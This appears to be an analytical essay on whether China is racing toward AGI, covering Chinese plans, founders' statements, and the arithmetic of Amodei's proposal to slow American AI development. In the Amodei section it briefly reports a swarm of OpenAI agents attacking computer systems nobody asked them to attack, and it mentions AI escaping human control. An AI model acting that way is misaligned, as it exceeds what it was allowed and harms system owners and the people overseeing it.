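The idea of an AI race with China can also support opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the danger of China building powerful AI first as a reason for stricter chip controls. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The goal of the race has also changed under President Trump, so a person can believe in an AI race with China without believing in a race to AGI. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, while David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said winning meant getting the world to run on American technology.

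None of this makes the race premise false. A company that profits from the belief that China is racing has reason to promote it whether or not it is true, so its statements are very weak evidence either way. Evidence the company doesn't control, such as Chinese budgets and data centres, matters much more. Officials could check Altman's 2017 claim, though, because it named a particular project. An intelligence official came to see the claim as a sales pitch, and that counts against it more than OpenAI's interest does.

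Critics of the race story have interests too. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want more cooperation with China, which is easier to defend if China isn't racing. The Transformer article draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent confirmation of his view. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation has also funded CSET, whose researchers argue that China is pursuing AGI, so its funding is little help in judging which side is right.

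### Hidden programmes and mixed motives

China would find it hard to hide an AGI effort on the American model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies could look for one by using grid data to monitor data centres' energy use, following chip smuggling, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. The paper also cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI.

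China's drive to make its own chips is a useful comparison. Chan describes an accelerated, whole-of-nation effort, with Huawei coordinating chip factories and equipment makers, and cites a Reuters report that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine. Beijing can therefore concentrate resources on a technology it considers vital, and outsiders learned a good deal about this effort. Defenders of the racing view may point out that China would need home-made chips for AGI, but it would also need them for phones, weapons and ordinary AI, and Chan traces the urgency to American export controls.

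If the Jamestown Foundation is right that adoption and frontier research form one strategy, Chan's three races could be part of a race to AGI. The emphasis on factories and robots would then be weaker evidence of intent than this camp supposes. But all four signs would still be missing, and a government can support both useful AI and frontier research for decades without trying to reach AGI first.

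R. David Edelman, a former White House official, challenges a different part of the case in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast he recorded with Chan in June. He agrees that "race" is too simple a word, but he thinks American politicians use the idea more to justify policies they already favour, whereas in China it is "more baked into the dynamic". This is hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story of a national race is mainly American. Edelman still thinks American laboratories are "chasing the prize" while the Chinese government and its laboratories pursue applications, so on his account China may well be racing, though not to AGI.

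### What has changed since 2025

ChinaTalk warned that its verdict reflected the situation in early 2025. The official tone has changed a little since then. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, so it is harder to say that the leadership ignores the subject. The Transformer article describes the wording as cautious and uncommitted, and reports no accompanying centralisation.

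Chan's view has held steady. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) wrote in February 2026 that it was puzzling that Beijing and Washington should differ so much over AGI when they see similar stakes in quantum technology, fusion and space. In June he said that China was "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but do not organise their efforts around AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh still called the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" in the 2026 Transformer article. Loke's argument predates the new plan.

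ChinaTalk's later *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that current assessments put China "not close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. That is a judgement about capability. As the title suggests, some people in China do hope to get there, so this piece gives less support than the newsletter's earlier work to the claim that nobody in China wants AGI.

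Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought the government was unlikely to withdraw its support for open models, a prediction that now looks less certain. Open models are hard to reconcile with a national effort to gain and keep a lead. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the summer's big AI conference in Shanghai, says that laboratory leaders reported no pressure to close their models, but press reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Restrictions would suggest that officials see these models as strategic assets, though their concern might be security or copying rather than AGI.

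By October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still found in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but they fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. There is a little evidence of how this might happen. Samm Sacks, an analyst at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

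## The case that the argument holds even if China is not racing

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead don't base their argument on what Chinese leaders want. They argue that Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so if the United States slowed down for long enough, Chinese developers would overtake it at their current pace. On this view, regular commercial improvements to Chinese chatbots limit American choices as much as a national AGI programme would. Even strong evidence that Beijing cares more about factories than AGI would not free the United States to slow down as much as it likes.

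### Amodei's limit on slowing down

In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew two different conclusions from how close China was in AI development. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that he said in Davos in January that "we can't" slow down, because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology "at a similar pace". In September, he called for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had been convinced by AI increasingly doing the work of building the next generation of AI, and by a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

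He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, while training continues. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Under his plan, each company first gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, companies in democracies then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments finally try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

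China limits the second step. Writing in ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that democracies can slow down by no more than American companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the CCP. If they slow by more, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". The phrase "CCP-associated" suggests that the state directs these projects, but the reasoning applies equally to a private company that ignores the Party's wishes.

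The limit also leaves room for some slowing, so it doesn't support the race argument's conclusion that the United States should not slow down at all. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, draws that conclusion. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Amodei also wants to protect the lead, but he would use some of it for safety. Choosing between their positions requires judging how dangerous haste is, and the size of the lead can't settle that. Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which 80,000 Hours finds hard to reconcile with his claim that every month counts.

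Even someone who does not fear Chinese domination has reason to accept Amodei's limit. If the danger is that AI escapes human control, a careless Chinese system could escape as easily as an American one. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, they would reach the dangerous level a few months after the Americans would have, so American restraint alone would delay the danger by only those few months.

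### Companies that reach AGI without a state decision

Competition between Chinese companies could be enough to keep them developing more capable AI. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. He felt he had no choice but to join what ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* translates as a "cruel arms race". Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to do this as well as he does within a year. He is only one engineer, but his reasons have nothing to do with the Party, and a government with no interest in AGI would have no reason to stop him.

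The state could also step in later. In July 2026, after the release of the strong Chinese model Kimi K3, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed three scenarios for how Beijing might govern AI, ranging from "Let It Rip" to full nationalisation. Even if the government paid little attention to AGI until a company had nearly built it, it could then take over the company's models and staff, and combine the company's chips with those of its rivals. Beijing's present lack of urgency is therefore weak evidence about who would control a Chinese AGI.

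A takeover is only a possibility, though, and Beijing might not gain much from it. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. If one of these models matched the best American ones, the Chinese state would have it without seizing anything, but every American laboratory would have it too, so China would catch up without getting ahead. A takeover would matter more if Chinese companies had stopped publishing their weights by then.

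### How long a lead lasts

Some simple arithmetic shows what Amodei's limit depends on. Measure progress in months at the pace the United States kept before it slowed down, and let the American lead be *L* months. The United States then moves at a fraction *s* of its old pace, and China at a fraction *r* of that same pace. After *t* months the United States has advanced by *st* and China by *rt*, so the lead has shrunk to *L* − (*r* − *s*)*t*. The two countries are level after

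*t* = *L* / (*r* − *s*)

months if *r* is greater than *s*. If *r* is equal to *s* or below it, China never catches up.

The table uses a lead of seven months, Epoch AI's average for how far Chinese models have trailed American ones, and an American slowdown to half speed (*s* = 0.5). The figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The last column shows the extra time gained by slowing down, (1 − *s*)*t*, which is how far American AI has by then fallen behind where it would have been at the old pace.

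| China's pace (*r*) | Months until China draws level | Extra time gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 5 months |
| 1.0 | 14 | 7 months |
| 0.7 | 35 | 17.5 months |
| 0.5 or less | Never | No limit |

When *r* is 1, the extra time always equals the lead, however sharply the United States slows. A complete halt would use up the seven-month lead in seven months, and a slowdown to 80% of the old pace would use it up in 35 months, but the United States would gain seven months in either case. Amodei's statement that democracies can slow by the amount of their lead is therefore exactly right if China keeps to the old American pace. It understates the extra time if China slows down as well, and overstates it if China speeds up.

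Seven months is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, but at *r* = 0.7 the United States gains 17.5 months, which is within his range. A moderate difference in China's pace could therefore determine whether his plan can work without a larger lead or an agreement with Beijing.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates have ranged from four to 14 months, which would put parity eight to 28 months away if China kept to the old pace. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, which is the usual meaning of the gap and what *L* means here. The second is how long China will need to reach today's American level, which is *L*/*r*. If the American lead is seven months, China would need seven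 months if *r* is 1 but ten if *r* is 0.7.

Neither country would really move at a constant pace. If American laboratories stopped using AI to do much of their research and Chinese laboratories continued, China might progress faster than the United States did before, as in the table's first row. Amodei worries that AI is starting to speed up its own development, which makes this case more important than it was a few years ago.

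### Whether China slows when America does

The main dispute is about *r*, which nobody has observed because American laboratories have not yet slowed down for long. If the United States slowed, an independent racer with its own chips and ideas would continue at about the same pace, while a fast follower would also slow because it would have less to follow.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, and can buy the same training data for much less by waiting a few months. Just knowing that something can be done also helps, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. Once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others put effort into reproducing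 it. For example, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, though little about it was public.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (2026) gives a stronger version of the idea, comparing China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. The skier may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If China depended on the United States this completely, it could narrow the gap but never close it, and Amodei's limit would disappear.

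China probably does not depend so completely on American advances. According to the same article, much of its progress is homegrown, and ChinaTalk estimates that without help from those advances China would be 13 or 14 months behind. Suppose China's own work, 13 months behind, continued at the old American pace while the United States moved at half speed. China would draw level after 13/(1 − 0.5), or 26 months, having averaged about 0.77 of the old American pace. Those 26 months are nearly twice the 14 in the table, so China's following helps the United States a good deal in this case but does not remove the limit. The estimate is rough, partly because China's own work also draws on American ideas and might slow down too.

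This calculation also suggests that blocking distillation would do less for pacing than its supporters hope. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026), Amodei urges policymakers in his essay to stop unauthorised distillation and to deny China advanced chips. Blocking distillation would widen the gap for a while, but China would still catch up through its own work after about 26 months. Denying China chips could delay that by slowing its work.

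The effect on the American lead also depends on how the United States slows down. ChinaTalk considers limits on the computing power that American companies use, or on AI that automates AI research, and concludes that they would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less ground than one might expect. The article also considers making companies hold finished models back for longer. Capabilities would keep growing inside the laboratories, so this isn't pacing, but Chinese companies would have older models to learn from. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies might lose about six months of progress, and the gap would stay roughly the same.

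China's aims therefore still matter to an argument meant to hold regardless of them, because a follower can choose to become more independent. If Beijing wanted AGI first, it could respond to an American slowdown by pooling its scattered chips, letting companies import the Nvidia chips it now discourages them from buying, and funding research that they now copy. All of this would raise *r*. A government that mainly wanted useful applications would have less reason to take these steps, and its laboratories would be more likely to slow down along with the American ones, even if Beijing never decided to hold them back. The evidence that China is not racing is therefore evidence for a lower *r* and supports a longer American slowdown than Amodei's rule allows.

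Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but find such certainty implausible. The same doubt applies to the assumption that *r* is 1.

### How large a lead is enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would extend the United States' lead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better" and fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

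Qian thinks much of the problem is psychological. Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet people in Washington still say that China is catching up, often citing its engineers, electricity or data. If better evidence about the gap doesn't reassure them, a larger gap may not either. Some ways of widening the lead, such as pushing American AI forward through recursive self-improvement, would also defeat the purpose of pacing, because that is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

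The arithmetic above let the United States use up its whole lead. If it wants to keep *M* months in reserve instead, it can slow down for (*L* − *M*)/(*r* − *s*) months. Qian is in effect asking what *M* should be. With a lead of seven months, a reserve of three, and China moving at the old American pace, a slowdown to half speed could last eight months and would add four months. Someone who insists on keeping the lead as large as possible at every moment in effect sets *M* equal to *L*, so the United States could never slow down unless China slowed at least as much.

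The best reply is that a lead provides time, and one can start using that time before the lead reaches any particular size. Seven months would allow some safety research, and 14 months would allow more. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), recommend extending the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks" and to gain leverage in negotiations. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but if it becomes necessary, they would start it when automated AI research passes a threshold of danger. The lead would then determine how long the slowdown lasts, but not when it starts. One can therefore want the largest possible lead before that point and still use some of it afterwards.

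People who hold this view have also given figures for the lead. Anthropic has written about securing a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That matches the year or two of extra time that Amodei wants, because if China does not slow down, gaining a year requires a year's lead. Aschenbrenner's figure is about two years, the top of the same range.

This partly answers Qian's question. It shows why pacing needn't wait for a minimum lead, but a country with a lead still has to decide how much of it to keep. Aschenbrenner's example of a six-month pause implies keeping about 18 months in reserve. That is more than twice the average lead that Epoch AI measured, so on his numbers the United States could not begin to slow down today.

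Choosing how large a reserve to keep also requires deciding what the lead is for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead on, by how much and for how long. A lead of a few months on benchmarks may bring little military advantage, which also depends on factors such as manufacturing, energy and alliances. A large reserve would be prudent if Chinese leaders would use parity to seek domination, but the United States could let the lead shrink much further if they would mostly use it to sell robots and software. An advocate of pacing could answer Qian's objection by stating in advance how small the lead may become before American companies speed up again.

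## What Chinese leaders have said and planned

Between 2017 and October 2026, China's leaders issued seven plans, guidelines and meeting summaries that are relevant to whether they want AGI. These documents consistently present AI as a source of national power. At least three of them use the Chinese term for general AI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but none is known to set a date for achieving it.

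### The 2017 plan and Xi's first study session

The State Council released the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Its best-known goal, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. In the plan, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to have a "first-mover advantage".

They also told officials to "remain oriented toward application" and let companies choose technical approaches. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) says that Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of particular uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation.

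The research chapters offer more evidence that Beijing already wanted AGI. Their goals include AI with "strong generalization capabilities", brain-inspired systems with common sense, and learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The last phrase refers to hybrid systems in which people and machines think together, although it sounds the most like AGI. The planners also wanted machines to sense the world better than people do, so a goal of exceeding humans could apply only to particular abilities.

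The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears in a list of theoretical topics. The Jamestown Foundation translates it as "general artificial intelligence", but DigiChina's translators, who specialised in Chinese technology policy, wrote "common AI". They evidently did not read the phrase in 2017 as a name for human-level AI.

Xi Jinping set out his own view of AI on 31 October 2018, at a Politburo study session on the subject. At these sessions, the Party's top leaders hear an expert's lecture and a speech from Xi. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who writes that the sessions help to build consensus, signal priorities to lower officials and improve leaders' image. They do not produce detailed policy.

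In a 2018 speech, Xi called AI an "important strategic handhold" for gaining "the initiative in global science and technology competition" and urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of research. He spent much of the speech on uses of AI in industry, schools, hospitals, care for the elderly, city management and public security. He also said that development should be "guided by demand and driven by the market", and there was little demand for AGI at the time. The speech shows that four years before ChatGPT, Xi already expected AI to affect the balance of power, but not that he had human-level AI in mind.

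### What *tongyong rengong zhineng* means

On 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. According to the official summary, it told officials to pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence), create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that earlier government plans rarely mentioned such systems.

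English versions of the sentence differed from the start. Jiang and Feng, reporters at the South China Morning Post, wrote that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI", while GovAI used the phrase "general artificial intelligence systems".

The Chinese phrase for artificial general intelligence, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous because *tongyong* can mean "general" or "for common use". Zhu Songchun of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence uses the phrase for human-level AI, but officials who speak of *tongyong* large models are describing how many uses a model has, not how intelligent it is.

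ChinaTalk's staged debate covers the main arguments about what the Politburo meant. The Believer says that AGI was "just about all anyone was talking about" in the spring of 2023, so leaders who used this term at such an important meeting must have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic replies that they may have been thinking only of chatbots, and cites the later *People's Daily* commentary, which explained the term as AI that can do many tasks and said such AI was still in its "early stages". Party media often publish commentaries like this to clarify a major announcement.

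The phrase "early stages" fits the modest reading slightly better, because a technology in its early stages normally exists already, as chatbots did in 2023 and AGI did not. Still, someone who saw chatbots as the first step toward human-level AI could have written the same sentence. The commentary makes it likely that the Politburo was talking about systems like ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the leaders expected such systems to stay at their 2023 level.

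The context also suggests a modest reading. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, the technology part of the readout is about building a modern industrial system, becoming self-reliant and keeping China's advantage in electric vehicles. Less than two weeks later, Xi again connected AI to a modern industrial system, according to Pan's *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*. This is better evidence than the *People's Daily* commentary because it comes from Xi himself.

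Although Baidu had to wait months for permission to release its chatbot, Chinese officials were in some hurry in 2023 to match ChatGPT, an American product that already existed. In April the internet regulator published draft rules requiring "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Scholars published objections, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the July version was softer. Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to the shock of ChatGPT and a weak economy, which made leaders willing to give up some control to catch up.

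### Winning the advantage in 2025

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 made Chinese leaders more confident, and the language of competition grew stronger. Gao Wen, who had given the lecture at the 2018 study session, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". He called the next stage "strong AI", which is less ambiguous than *tongyong* AI because it usually means a machine with something like a human mind. Gao's article is clearer evidence of interest in AGI than the Politburo readout, although he has much less authority than the Politburo.

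Around the same time, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". He may have wanted to reassure Americans, as ChinaTalk's Believer argues. But he led the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which would probably have been involved in any national AGI project, so his words deserve more weight than a diplomat's. His statement would still allow vigorous competition, provided it was not "unrestrained".

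Xi held a second Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to a CSET translator's note, the Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, and the only earlier one on AI was in 2018. At that rate, it would have held about 50 sessions on other subjects in between, so AI was not a regular topic at these meetings.

People who think China is racing and people who think it isn't can both quote this speech. CSET's translation is titled "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications", but in it Xi also explains how to "win superiority in the field of AI". The Jamestown Foundation translates the competitive phrase once as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and once as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". The first version will remind English readers of the argument about a decisive strategic advantage, if they know it. The Chinese phrase means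 something closer to getting in early and gaining an edge, which a leader could equally say about electric cars.

Xi wanted China to win by making breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and by mastering advanced chips and basic software so that it would not depend on foreign suppliers. An AGI programme would need all of this, but so would an AI industry that expected more American sanctions.

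The racing view finds its best support at the start of the readout, where Xi, in CSIS's bilingual version, wants to make full use of the "new whole-nation system". Under this system, the state directs ministries, laboratories and companies toward a shared goal, and a crash programme would probably use it. But the same sentence links the system to self-reliance and applications, and ChinaTalk found that Xi had spoken of such mobilisation only in the abstract and had not turned it into a push for AGI.

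Singer and Sheehan give a reason to doubt that confidence will lead China to race toward AGI. They find that since 2017 Chinese leaders have loosened control over AI companies when they felt behind and tightened it when they felt strong. DeepSeek complicated this pattern because it raised leaders' confidence while the economy was still weak.

### AI Plus

In August 2025, the State Council issued its opinions on AI Plus, which set targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy and says America has nothing like it.

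The targets measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable it is. China could meet them with smartphones, customer-service programs and factory software that fall far short of AGI. The premier had already used the slogan in his annual reports to the legislature, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic had joked that it meant "AI + literally anything but AGI".

The best argument that China is racing toward AGI comes from the passages on science. The State Council wants large models for scientific work and new, AI-driven ways of doing research. Proponents of the race argument think AGI would be decisive largely because it would automate research, so a Chinese effort to do that would matter even if nobody called it AGI. But the government later named quantum technology, life sciences, new materials, new energy and 6G as the fields for this work. The list doesn't include AI research, which someone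 hoping for recursive self-improvement would want to automate first.

### The five-year plan of 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is the most authoritative Chinese text to mention general AI in any detail. According to the opening of NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), the plan follows recommendations from the Party's Central Committee, and one of its main purposes is to set out the state's strategic intentions. The national legislature passed the plan in March 2026.

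AI is far more prominent in this plan than in the previous one. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's forum, counts 52 mentions, up from six in the 2021 plan, and notes military language such as "storm heavily fortified positions". The tone is also more confident. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun as saying that five years earlier Chinese science officials felt they were "still doing the catching up".

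The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI in its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data, which encourages work on AI agents, embodied intelligence and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (English translation by Euclera). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. But the 2017 plan contains the same Chinese term, so that is true only if the term meant something weaker then.

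Experts in DigiChina's forum disagree on how to translate the new passage. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, prefers "general-purpose AI" and thinks the phrase refers to how people use a system, not to humanlike intelligence. Paul Triolo translates it as "artificial general intelligence".

The context supports Triolo's reading. The next sentence promotes "general-purpose large language models" alongside models for particular industries. China already has many general-purpose models, so the planners would not need to explore pathways to general AI if the term meant only AI with many uses. They probably had something more capable in mind, though they did not specify how much more. The 2026 passage is therefore better evidence of official interest in AGI than the 2023 readout, and the translation has to be decided separately for each document.

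The plan mentions general intelligence again in a list of goals for frontier science, where the item on brain research commits the government to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is firmer than "explore", and the goal fits the claim by CSET's researchers that China is pursuing AGI by routes other than language models. But the phrase comes at the end of an item mostly about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. The separate item on AI in the same list covers chips, software, model design, interpretability and data, and does not mention general intelligence.

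In Euclera's translation, the plan promises "unconventional measures" for chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list is open-ended, and better chips would help an AGI project, but AI isn't on it. MIT FutureTech, however, reports that China has promised "extraordinary measures" in its bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In the chapter on AI Plus, the planners want China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", which is plainly a competitive goal, but one about using AI in industry.

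The plan also promises feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". This matters because scattered chips have been one of the main reasons to doubt that China is racing. The studies may not lead to construction, and such clusters could also serve ordinary customers. But the promise of feasibility studies isn't good evidence that the planners are putting the idea off, since they use the same phrase for China's proposed research station on the moon.

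The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal rather than a task for 2026. The omission is good evidence about urgency because the same leadership released the two documents in the same month.

### The guidelines of October 2026

In October 2026, the Party leadership and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", their term for growth based on advanced technology. VOA reports that the 19 measures include bringing AI into more factories and consumer products, becoming technologically self-reliant and setting up systems to monitor AI risks. VOA mentions no goal of building AGI.

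One of the measures is meant to discourage speculative or duplicative investment. The government could use it to concentrate chips and money in fewer organisations, which would help an AGI effort. However, a government that feared losing a race would be more likely to tolerate some waste. American companies are building overlapping data centres at enormous cost because they fear losing.

The guidelines came out a few weeks after Dario Amodei warned that AI was beginning to accelerate its own development. If Chinese leaders had decided they needed a sprint, the guidelines would have been an early opportunity to announce one. But documents like this take time to draft and clear, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing reacted to the events of September.

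### What ministries and cities did

Lower-level officials had to decide how to act on what the leaders said. After the 2017 plan, the central government launched an AI "megaproject", but ChinaTalk's Skeptic says the effort spent only about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

The industry ministry's projects for *tongyong* AI, which followed the 2023 Politburo meeting, were also modest. Their planned 1,024-chip data centres were about 1% of the size of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building, which suggests that officials did not think the Politburo urgently wanted human-level AI.

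Local governments showed more enthusiasm. In 2023 Beijing issued measures with general AI in their title, promising platforms for testing general AI, operating systems for large models, and applications in city government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Anhui adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and more than 300 teams entered its competition in the city of Wuhu. Guangdong and later Shanghai also announced initiatives. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024 to work on large models and scientific computing.

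ChinaTalk's Skeptic accepts that the local programmes may mark a shift, since no earlier policies had focused specifically on general-purpose AI. But the details are mostly about services such as healthcare and urban management. Provinces and cities also competed to become AI hubs after the 2017 plan, offering research parks and generous subsidies, according to Singer and Sheehan. Provinces that want to attract companies have reason to adopt the leadership's latest term.

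Beijing is a partial exception, because interest in general AI there seems to have predated the Politburo meeting and come partly from scientists and city officials. The city issued its measures less than four weeks after the meeting, so officials had probably started on them earlier, and the institute they supported under Zhu dates from 2020.

None of these programmes amounts to a central AGI project. ChinaTalk found no such project in early 2025, and the plans published since then do not announce one. One could begin within parts of the five-year plan, such as the study of very large computing clusters, the brain-inspired system, or the national science projects intended for 2035, which the planners want to start early. If the government named AGI as the purpose of any of these and gave it a budget, the case that the state is racing would be much stronger.

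### Targets and dates

Chinese planners have set dates for many of their goals in AI.

| Date | Target | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan | 2017 plan |
| 2025 | Core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan; some technologies lead the world | 2017 plan |
| 2027 | More than 70% adoption of smart devices and agents | AI Plus |
| 2030 | More than 90% adoption | AI Plus |
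| 2030 | Core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan; China is the world's main centre of AI innovation | 2017 plan |
| 2035 | An "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" | AI Plus |

China could meet nearly all of these targets without AGI. The possible exception is the goal of being the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. If an American company built AGI before then, China could hardly claim to have met that goal without an equivalent system. The 2017 plan could therefore become a commitment to pursue AGI, but only if Chinese leaders came to expect AGI by 2030. Nothing they have published shows that they do.

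The Chinese government may have set no date for general AI because nobody knows how long the research will take, not because it is indifferent. Its five-year plan gives figures for things it knows how to build, such as about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 advanced 5G base stations, but none for a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which it clearly wants. However, Chinese leaders have published nothing to suggest that they are planning their spending around an expected date for AGI, as an American company that expects it in two years does.

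### What the public record leaves out

Nobody outside the leadership has a transcript of what the Politburo said about AI. According to DigiChina, the fullest public account of Xi's remarks in April 2025 is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency. The report says that Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured that day and made recommendations, which the members discussed. It doesn't include the recommendations, so readers can't tell from it whether he told the members that AGI was near or that it was unrealistic.

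Public documents can also lag behind what leaders think. The Politburo first mentioned general AI five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the term did not appear in a five-year plan for almost three more years. If Xi had become convinced in the summer of 2026 that AGI was close, the published plans might not yet show it. Orders for chips, new computing sites and the transfer of researchers could show it sooner.

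The leaders' goals don't fully determine how the state's support for AI is used. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, points out in DigiChina's forum that the new plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches and distribute funds in state projects. A company that wants AGI could use that freedom to pursue it with government money, even if the officials who approved the project mainly wanted better factories.

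## What Chinese AI companies want and who pays for it

The heads of at least five leading Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba) say they are trying to build AGI. In early 2025, most of these companies had little money compared with their American rivals. Several have raised a good deal more since then, partly from state-owned investors, but the American companies still have far more.

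### What the founders say

Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's destination is AGI. He used the English letters "AGI" in the original, which Chan quotes, so the ambiguity of the Chinese term does not apply. The fullest account of his plans is a transcript, leaked in July 2026, of a four-hour meeting with investors. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the comments only as "widely attributed" to him, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

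The main point has better support. Before the leak, Bloomberg reported that Liang had told investors he put AGI ahead of short-term profit, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly prioritizes AGI research over quick profits despite billions in funding*. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that he promised investors the laboratory would continue to pursue AGI.

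ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that, in the leaked account, Liang calls AGI the "main quest". He thinks the most important unsolved problem is how to make a model that keeps learning, and admits that his team does not yet know how. He expects AI research to reach a stage of "self-iteration", after which AI systems will solve robotics as well. CSET's researchers describe the opposite route, in which robots help produce AGI.

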